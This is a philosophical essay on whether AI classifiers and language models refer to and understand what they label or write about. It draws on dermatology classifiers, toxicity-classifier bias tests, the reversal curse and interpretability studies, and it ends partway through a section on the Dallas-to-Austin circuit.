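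The most important further fact is who labelled the training photographs. If a laboratory examined every lesion, a high score reduced the loss when the lesion was a melanoma. If doctors labelled the photographs by eye, a high score reduced the loss when they labelled the lesion a melanoma, even if they were wrong. Training would then have rewarded the network for repeating the doctors' mistakes, so it is hard to see why the score's function would be to indicate the disease itself. We could appeal to the designers' intentions, but the score's meaning would then be derived from those intentions, as a map's meaning is derived from its maker's.

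**Dispositional accounts.** The classifier is disposed to give high scores to inked moles, so on the simplest dispositional account its label applies to them. We could count only its responses in conditions that the instructions list in advance, such as unmarked skin seen through a dermatoscope, the lighted magnifier that dermatologists use. But the miss rate can depend heavily on the conditions. According to *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, one such network missed 7.5% of melanomas in images from a dermatoscope and 35.9% in ordinary close-ups. As with the barn façades, we also have to decide which clinics to include when we measure the classifier's reliability. And if an unusual melanoma always gets a low score in perfect conditions, this account implies that the low score is correct.

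The conclusion would change if the classifier were disposed to correct itself. A dermatologist who realises that the purple came from a pen will discount it and take back what she said. The classifier in the 2019 experiment gave better answers after the images were cropped, but people did the cropping, and nothing in the network marked the second score as a correction of the first.

**Inferentialist accounts.** For Brandom, the classifier has only a label, like the wand that detects "grivey" things. It cannot infer "malignant" or "somebody should remove this" from "melanoma". Some classifiers convert their scores into percentages that add up to 100, so when "melanoma" goes up, something else must go down. This doesn't show that they understand which labels rule each other out. If the list included both "melanoma" and "skin cancer", raising one would still tend to lower the other, although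 the first implies the second.

In the experiments on texture, people drew the inference for the network. The network had separate outputs for narrow categories, such as breeds of dog, and Burgert and colleagues added up the scores for these categories to get a score for the broader one. This step relied on the inference from "It's a terrier" to "It's a dog", but the network could produce its scores without that inference.

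An inferentialist would see a stronger case for understanding in a system that raised its score for "malignant" whenever it raised its score for "melanoma", and lowered both when given a clear biopsy result. As with the parrot, one such connection might only make the label longer, but many would be harder to dismiss.

### When a label sends a patient home

Perhaps a label gets consequences when a hospital acts on it. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance for the health service in England, allows hospitals to use a system called DERM to assess skin lesions while they collect more evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 18 hospital trusts now use DERM, which discharges people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. This could save a lot of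 work, since only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*.

When DERM classifies a lesion as harmless, the patient can be discharged. This is more than a regular effect, like rust weakening iron, because hospitals have rules about whom they may send home, and discharging a patient with melanoma is wrong by those rules. The label therefore seems to have consequences of the kind Brandom requires.

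But people made the rules and have to answer for the discharge. Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, says NICE recommends that a dermatologist also review patients with the darkest skin types. That recommendation limits what a hospital is entitled to do based on the label, but it doesn't require the classifier to respond differently to a picture.

A robot could likewise clear Brandom's attic by throwing away every box with a red sticker. The stickers would describe the boxes to the owner even if the robot didn't understand them. Similarly, "harmless" on a DERM report can be a full description of a lesion for doctors and patients who know what follows from it. Connecting the classifier to an appointment system gives its label more effects, but doesn't make the classifier draw inferences.

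Greater accuracy wouldn't make up for this. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. The less experienced clinicians may be worse than the model at recognising a melanoma, but they know that it is a cancer and can spread.

### Swapping "gay" and "straight"

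We can test a text classifier by changing one word and seeing whether the label changes. Many websites use toxicity classifiers to score how abusive comments are. In 2019 Sahaj Garg and colleagues pointed out that such classifiers could rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The likely reason is similar to the one for purple ink. If abusive comments in the training data mention gay people more often than harmless comments do, the word "gay" helps the classifier predict toxicity, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

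The test is to swap identity words, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian", in many sentences and compare the scores. This shows whether the label depends on a word that shouldn't affect it. The swaps aren't substitution inferences like the ones about Franklin, because "gay" and "straight" apply to different people.

Failing this test is good evidence that a classifier's "toxic" label is partly a response to the mention of a group. Passing shows much less, because a classifier that called every comment harmless would also pass. A classifier that deleted identity words before scoring would pass too, but it would miss the difference between "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they rarely do.

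A better test would also include pairs that should get different scores, such as "Gay people deserve respect" and "Gay people deserve contempt". A classifier that passed both parts would be responding to more than the presence of a group's name. But both parts test only when the classifier applies the word "toxic", which is half of what Dummett thought a theory of meaning should cover. Neither tests the other half, which is whether the classifier can conclude anything from a comment's being toxic, for example that the comment isn't polite or that it might hurt somebody.

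The test should also use sentences and groups that weren't in the training data. Otherwise a classifier might pass by memorizing the listed pairs, as the pigeons memorized the X-rays, and still call a harmless sentence toxic because it mentions a group that wasn't on the list.

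## Do language models refer to the things they write about?

A skin classifier only scores pictures, but a language model can write that melanoma is a cancer, that it may spread, and that a doctor should look at the mole. A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. As *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains, developers start with *pre-training*, in which a program adjusts the network's weights, often using trillions of words of text, to make the token that actually came next more probable. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

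### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. The octopus manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no idea what to suggest.

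Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Those intentions usually concern things outside language, such as bears. The octopus has only the signals, so it cannot work out what they are about. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't work out what the text is about either.

Today's models give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure no longer predicts well what they will do. But the argument doesn't depend on that failure, since an octopus that happened to give good advice would still have learned only which signals follow which. It matters more that many models no longer learn only from text. They also take in images, and developers connect them to tools that let them look things up, run programs and act on the results. Bender and Koller's conclusion, as it stands, doesn't apply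 to such models.

But images may not be enough for reference. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, describes a hypothetical device that records everything people see, hear and feel and every movement they make. A model trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "bear" with the sight and sound of bears. But it would be learning from records of people's encounters with bears, much as a text model learns from their descriptions. A live camera would give the model a more direct connection to bears, but a large brown dog might also cause it to write "bear", so the disjunction problem remains.

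In any case, nobody alive has seen Aristotle, and people refer to him all the time.

### Inheriting a name

Suppose some ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. He has done so even though he may know nothing about Peano except this false sentence, which he has just read. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model is more like the ants or like Luke.

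Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, as Kripke's theory of names implies. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. Bender and Koller are right that the shapes of words don't determine what they refer to, but the model learned from words that people had already used to refer to things. If the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its "Peano" refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would think he was referring to Peano.

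Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that models merely get round the grounding problem by exploiting text that people have already connected with the world. This fairly describes how models work, but it doesn't show that their words fail to refer. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* observes, most people who talk about enriched uranium also depend on others to connect the term with the world.

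#### Does passing on a name take an intention?

Language models may not meet Kripke's requirement that each new speaker intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention can't be very demanding, because children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention to use words as others do. Gary Ostertag argues that models don't have such an intention and that their words don't refer. Steffen Koch uses Kripke's theory to argue that their words do refer. Jessica Pepp, among others, thinks a model's words could get their meaning from people's words without the model intending anything.

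Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" uses the name with a new intention, which can break its link with the emperor. This doesn't show that every such link needs an intention to maintain it. Training seems to maintain the link in another way, because a model that stopped using "Napoleon" as people do would make worse predictions.

A parrot could also pick up "Napoleon" from its owner and never use it to name anything else. If a word's history is enough for it to refer, the parrot's word refers to the emperor, and its "red" refers to red even if it squawks at random. We can accept this by distinguishing, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, between a word's referring to something and a speaker's referring to it. But then we learn no more about a model from the fact that its words refer than we do about the parrot. Luke and Izzy seem to be referring to Peano themselves, and the history of the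 name doesn't show that a model does that.

### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without having any ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" and defend it against the obvious objection that models write sentences nobody has written before.

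Lederman and Mahowald begin with a page from a biography of Shakespeare that falls into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The copy is still about Shakespeare, but its meaning is *derivative*, since it comes from the biographer's words. Their second example is a program that picks single words at random from a pile of books. Each word it prints may still have its old meaning. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck connects its parts.

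Suppose a program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. The models produce intelligible text because people trained them on intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a completely new sentence can have derivative meaning.

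Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using only the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model couldn't have inherited the reference from earlier uses.

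A bibliotechnist could look for a human intention somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** But a model without this training could probably do the task too.
- **Its creators,** as a thermometer's makers intend its numbers to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model for chatting and another build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to someone only in the first team's model.
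- **The user who asked for the name.** But a random process might have generated the same request.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in the sand, and those marks don't mean anything.

They think it is simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. On the theory they call *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, which is close to McCarthy's view of thermostats. They argue that anybody who takes interpretationism seriously should become more confident that models have intentions, but they don't claim to have shown that the theory is true.

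Another explanation, which they don't discuss, is that the model may internally substitute the new name for the old one. If a fault in a word processor changed every "Robespierre" in a biography to "Marion Starlight", the book would still be about Robespierre. Researchers could test whether something similar happens in the model by replacing its internal activity for Robespierre with its activity for Danton. If the facts about Marion Starlight changed to match, the new name would depend on the old one in the right way. We could then explain the new name's reference without deciding whether the model intends anything.

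This explanation doesn't cover Lederman and Mahowald's second example, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which had no names before. Perhaps the model could introduce each name with a description, such as "the tower on the left", whose words already refer. But if a model can name something it has just made and then use the name consistently, it is doing more than a library does.

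### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the opposite conclusion with an argument that has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, because she meant the animal. On their view, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her hearers have good reason to interpret it otherwise.

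They think the point applies to every word, because any string of sounds could belong to many different languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which dialect she is speaking. The intention can be implicit. Sita has two concepts that she expresses with the word "bat", and she means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to speak.

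These examples show that a speaker's intention can settle which meaning a word has, but not that a sentence is meaningless without such an intention. If nothing settled which kind of bat a sentence was about, it would be more natural to call the sentence ambiguous. Often the rest of the text does seem to settle it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." It is very hard to believe their claim that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer, and that we choose the animal only because that reading is more useful to us.

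Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise, that models lack even implicit intentions. Tokens often aren't meaningful units. The token for "bat" has the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and the same kind of network can learn to predict protein structures, so nothing inside the model indicates that its numbers stand for words.

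The point about vectors is true only of a token's initial vector. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer of the network then updates the vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket, which is at least something like having two concepts for one word. They also warn against inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its pre-training rewarded only that, which they call the redescription fallacy. The comparison with proteins would also imply that people can't see or hear, since nothing in a single nerve signal indicates whether it came from an eye or an ear.

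#### Their answer to externalists

Mandelkern and Linzen are *externalists*, who think facts outside a speaker's head help determine what her words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that, but they reply that Luke's word refers to Peano only because he defers to the person he learned it from. His deference consists in having acquired a concept of Peano, which now leads him to use the name. If he later called his aardvark "Peano", a different concept would explain his use of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models have no such concepts, so this reply depends on their second premise.

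They also object to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's suggestion that a name used by a system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Suppose most of a model's information about the name "Muhammad" comes from the famous boxer. When the model tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name would, on this view, refer to the boxer. This is a good objection to Cappelen and Dever, but Kripke's theory avoids it. The customer's name was in the text the model was answering, so the history of this use of "Muhammad" leads back to him.

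Against Lederman and Mahowald, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but whose words mean completely different things. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But the community's writing is intelligible to its own members, so the example changes what the text means, not whether it is intelligible. A photocopier would also produce identical copies of their books and ours, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have the meaning of the original, because a photocopier doesn't alter the text. That distinguishes it from a language model, but it has nothing to do with whether the machine can tell English from the other language.

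If the text models write were meaningless, as they claim, we would need to explain how people learn so much from it. They answer that we pretend a competent speaker wrote it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". The ants' trail can have ersatz meaning too, but nobody could learn much about arithmetic by reading ant trails. Models are a useful source because what they write depends on what people have written about the world, whether or not anyone is pretending.

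### Functions from feedback

Mollo and Millière try to show that a model's internal states, as well as its words, can be about the world. Like Dretske and Millikan, they appeal to information and function. A model's states carry information about dogs indirectly, because dogs affected the people who wrote the training text. It is harder to explain where the states' function comes from.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that training after pre-training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the people prefer accurate answers, training will preserve internal states that help the model get facts right. Such a state then has the function of carrying information about, for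 example, which city is the capital of Australia. The model can still write that the capital is Sydney, in which case the state has failed to perform its function.

But raters, like the doctors who label photographs by eye, can only reward what they believe is accurate, so these states may function only to indicate what raters will approve of. Models that act could avoid this problem. For example, if training rewards a model only when the program it writes runs, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it.

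Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training alone can create such functions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its internal activity nevertheless indicated whether each square was empty, held one of the player's own pieces or held one of the opponent's. When researchers changed this activity so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

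This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses what it represents. But an Othello board is an unusually easy case, because the moves completely determine the position, whereas no amount of text about a dog determines where the dog is now. Mollo and Millière accept that games are special, and expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited areas. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the important question is whether a model's states connect with things in the world and not just with other representations, but thinks Mollo and Millière haven't answered it.

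#### Two identical models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to any view on which only models trained on human feedback can refer. Suppose developers take a pre-trained model, A, and put a copy of it, B, through this further training. A is already so good that the training changes nothing, so the two models still have identical parameters. The view implies that B's words refer and A's don't. It also implies that if people download copies of both, and copies of those copies, some will refer and others won't, even though nobody could find any difference between them, which Søgaard thinks is absurd.

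This is a version of the Swampman problem, and defenders of historical functions already have to accept that exact duplicates can differ in this way. Copying makes the result look stranger, but a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. Mollo and Millière also have an easier reply, which is that A may have had the functions all along if pre-training can create them.

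Søgaard can't object in general to the idea that history affects reference, because he thinks names can refer through chains of speakers. On that view, two identical models, one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids by "water". His objection is more plausible if it is only about whether a model refers to anything at all, since it would be surprising if that depended on a round of training that had no effect.

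### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard organizes the debate around two questions. The first is whether models grasp relations between expressions, such as the inference from "car" to "vehicle". The second is whether their words refer and, if so, why.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? | Some defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
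| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Pavlick; Lyre |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because the model is part of a chain of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald; Koch |
| 5 | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Butlin; *The Vector Grounding Problem* |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, for the reasons in both 3 and 4 | Søgaard |

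He argues that the fourth position makes reference too easy. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would still be causally connected to everything in its training text. Lederman and Mahowald can exclude that model because it wouldn't produce intelligible text, but in doing so they would concede that what happens inside a model matters as well as its history.

Søgaard argues that internal structure contributes to reference, citing experiments in which researchers built bilingual dictionaries without using any translations. When each word is represented as a point in a space, the English and French points form similar patterns. A program can rotate one pattern until it fits the other, then pair each English word with the nearest French one. Søgaard argues that this wouldn't work if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations, so they must have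 learned something more.

A program's ability to match sentences across two languages doesn't show that its words refer to anything. French speakers infer "C'est un animal" from "C'est un chien", just as English speakers infer "It's an animal" from "It's a dog". If the two languages have similar networks of inferences, a program could match them using those networks alone. It might even match the English and French versions of a long fantasy novel, although the names of the dragons don't refer to anything.

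Matching words with pictures is better evidence, because real dogs caused the photographs of dogs. Søgaard cites work in which the patterns in language models resemble those in models trained on images, though later tests with much larger collections of pictures found only rough agreement. He distinguishes *weak* reference, a relation to some other representation of the world, from *strong* reference, a relation to the world itself. He claims to have evidence only for weak reference, while most of the people he disagrees with were asking about strong reference.

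His sixth position is still attractive, because different words may need different explanations. He suggests that structure is the natural explanation for colour words and chains of communication for names. Colours do have a rich structure, in which red, for example, is closer to orange than to green. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use to display them. It could then produce suitable codes for other colour words. This shows how much structure a model can learn from text, but the researchers had to supply the first few pairs. If structure can't connect "red" with a colour without such examples, then even colour words may depend partly on people who used them for things they had seen.

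## Do language models grasp what follows from their words?

A language model that writes "red" will also write that a scarlet card is red and that a card which is red all over isn't green, whatever "red" refers to when the model writes it. A model trained only on text can go from one sentence about red to another almost indefinitely, making what Sellars calls moves within language, but it has never responded to a red thing. The parrot responds reliably to red things, which is something like Sellars's language-entry move, but it infers nothing from its squawk.

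The contrast is less sharp for models that take in images or act through tools. Inferentialists disagree about what a text-only model lacks. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think such a model fits hyper-inferentialism, the view that relations between sentences are enough for meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on an inferentialist account, meaning requires some interaction with the world. Before deciding who is right, we need to know whether models draw inferences or only write sentences that look like the result of inference.

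### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that models probably have some of what gives human words their meaning, which they call *conceptual role*. On this view, which is close to the causal version of inferential role, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts in the same mind.

They first argue that reference can't be what gives words their meaning in general. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. We can even reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio. Their best example is "postage stamp". We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, and pheromone stamps made by intelligent ants. Nobody thought of these when learning the word, but we recognise them as stamps because we know roughly what a stamp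 does: you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter.

The example shows that people don't learn "postage stamp" by learning a list of stamps. A referentialist can agree and say the word refers to whatever does a stamp's job. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that reference can be part of a concept's role, but they treat it as optional: it matters for "water" and not for "justice".

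They also argue that because people's concepts produced the text, a program might infer those concepts from the text, as one can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They compare this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

This makes it plausible that a model could recover conceptual roles, but it doesn't show that one has. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the question is empirical, and say we can answer it only by finding out how a model's internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or architecture. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial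 sense.

Millière and Buckner list several objections. Ned Block, on whose work Piantadosi and Hill rely, wasn't sure whether conceptual role is content or only helps determine it. The roles he described also connect what a creature senses with what it does, and a text-only model has no obvious equivalent of either. Finally, a model may only simulate these roles by learning which words go together. Floridi and colleagues similarly object that the patterns models learn are "shadows of meaningful human language use, not meaning itself."

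The worry about simulation is the easiest to investigate. If a model writes "It's a dog" after "It's a terrier" only because it has stored that pair of sentences, it should fail when we change the wording or the task. If it has states for terriers and dogs that it can use in other inferences, we should be able to find those states.

### Brandom's three parts of language

Arai and Tsugawa ask how well inference, substitution and anaphora, the three parts of Brandom's account, describe a language model. Inference seems to fit best. Programmers wrote rules of logic into older AI systems, but language models learned from people's writing to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple". They conclude that models make material inferences, which don't rely on the premise that all apples are fruit. That seems hasty, because a network could have learned the general premise too.

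They also point out that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, with nothing to indicate that only the first is true by definition. They think this weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows, which they take to depend on a distinction between truths by definition and other truths. But Fodor and Lepore reach the same conclusion even if there is no such distinction, so pointing to a system that doesn't make it doesn't answer their objection.

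For anaphora, Arai and Tsugawa point to *attention*, the mechanism a network uses to pass information between tokens. When an older model, BERT, read "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", they found that part of the model strongly connected "it" with "that" and "pig". This is a plausible way to keep track of what a pronoun refers to, but the connection may not affect the model's output. A better test would weaken the connection and see whether the model still drew its conclusions about the pig.

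They admit that language models don't fully match Brandom's account of substitution. Brandom identifies singular terms by the fact that we can substitute them in both directions. No model sorts its words by checking for this, but neither do people. Brandom was describing a pattern in the inferences that speakers accept, so we should ask whether a model's inferences follow the same pattern.

### Learning that A is B but not that B is A

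Anyone who learns that Franklin was the first Postmaster General can also tell you that the first Postmaster General was Franklin. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't make this kind of reversal.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment that tested GPT-3 on facts no model could have met before. The researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random to make imaginary celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked it about the celebrities. When it had learned the description first and the question gave the description,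 it named the right person about 97% of the time. When a question reversed the order of training, it was almost never right, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time when asked questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" Given a parent's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time.

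*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives a general definition. For a relation *R* between *a* and *b*, the model copes with

*a R b*

but has difficulty with the same fact in the form

*b R*⁻¹ *a*,

where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse relation, as "is a child of" is the inverse of "is a parent of".

This definition covers two different failures. The invented celebrities test symmetric substitution, since "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" are two terms for one person. The question about Tom Cruise's mother tests whether the model can get from "mother" to "son", which doesn't involve swapping two names for the same thing. That result also has a simpler partial explanation, since far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

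This probably happens because models learn by predicting what comes next. Learning from a sentence that ends with "Uriah Hawthorne" makes that name more probable after the description, but doesn't train the model to produce the description after the name.

Models can, however, answer in either direction if the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne is in the prompt. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that they can also pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list, though only if the name came first in training. So models can make the substitution when both terms are in the prompt, but often can't retrieve the second term from memory. People have a milder version of this problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

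GPT-3 seems to have acquired from its extra training a tendency to complete one kind of sentence, which is much narrower than Brandom's commitment to treat two terms as interchangeable. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-3 had learned who Uriah Hawthorne was, but not that it could reason about him when told who he was.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names and some other phrases left intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. But teaching a model each fact in both directions resembles teaching the parrot two responses to the same portrait. It would be more impressive if the model could then reverse a new fact it had seen in only one direction.

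GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be read as describing the models of late 2026. Researchers were still interested in the problem this year, as the title of *The Illusion of Latent Generalization: Bi-directionality and the Reversal Curse* (2026) indicates.

### Knowing the definition but not the thing

If a student can explain exactly what a haiku is, her teacher will assume that she can recognise one. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can't assume this about a model. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and the questions catch most of them. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does and still pass. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

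The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce its own, or edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. They report failure rates of 55% for classifying and 40% for each of the other tasks. These rates are scaled so that guessing counts as 100%, which makes them sound worse than they are. In a yes-or-no classification, where a guess is right half the time, a rate of 55% means that about 27% of the answers were wrong.

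In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Rhyme may be an unfair test for a system that learns mostly from spelling, but many of the other concepts tested have nothing to do with sound.

Applying a definition to a written example is itself an inference, so these models lacked part of a word's inferential role when they could define it but not apply it. Someone who knows that a sonnet has fourteen lines and that a poem has twelve should conclude that the poem isn't a sonnet. A model that recites the definition and still calls the poem a sonnet fails to draw that conclusion. By contrast, the person who can pick out elms without knowing that they are trees can apply the word but misses an inference from it.

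Both kinds of test show that one good answer isn't enough to conclude that a model has the connections a person would have. But all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later models have done things that are hard to reconcile with such a patchy grasp of inference.

### Proofs that a computer can check

*Aristotle* (Tudor Achim and colleagues, 2025) describes Harmonic's AI system of the same name, which solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The system writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Olympiad's problems are new each year, so the system couldn't simply have memorised the answers. Millière and Buckner also report that language models are getting better at competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

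Mathematicians constantly replace one side of an equation with the other, so a model that couldn't use an equation in both directions would be useless at this kind of work. The proofs therefore support the milder reading of the reversal curse, that it is a problem of memory. They also fit Piantadosi and Hill's argument. Prime numbers can't be seen, so mathematical words are the best candidates for words that get their meaning from inference alone, if any words do.

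But making valid inferences isn't enough for understanding, because Lean does that too. It can check a proof about prime numbers, but hardly anyone would say it understands what a prime number is. Aristotle, unlike Lean, had to find its proofs. At each stage, endless valid steps lead nowhere, and choosing a useful one seems to require some grasp of what would follow from it.

Lean also rejects a model's bad steps and lets it try again, so we can't tell from the finished proof how often the model went wrong along the way. Ordinary conversation has no such checker for inferences like "It's a brown cow, so it's dangerous". The proofs show that models can draw long chains of good inferences in mathematics, and it would be surprising if none of that ability carried over to other subjects, but they don't establish that a model which defines "sonnet" correctly will also apply the word correctly.

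### Two conditions for an internal representation

Another way to find out whether a model has drawn an inference is to look for the steps inside it. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something:

- **The information condition.** The state reliably carries information about the thing.
- **The use condition.** The system uses that information in producing its later states and its output.

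Grammatical number is one example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Researchers can train a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about number. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers erase it while disturbing as little else as possible. In one such study, the model became worse at choosing the verb.

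Probes themselves need careful testing. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model's activity represented a statement as true, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. If the probes had found a representation of truth, adding "not" should have reversed their output. They may have detected only a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

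### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used interventions to study an inference about the world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person who didn't already know the answer would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But a model might go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because the three words often occur together.

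The researchers first built a substitute for parts of the model out of simpler units, called features, each of which tends to respond to something people can recognise. They named the features by looking at the texts that activated them. When they traced how the features affected one another, they found this sequence:

1. "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
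3. Together, these activated features that favour the word "Austin".

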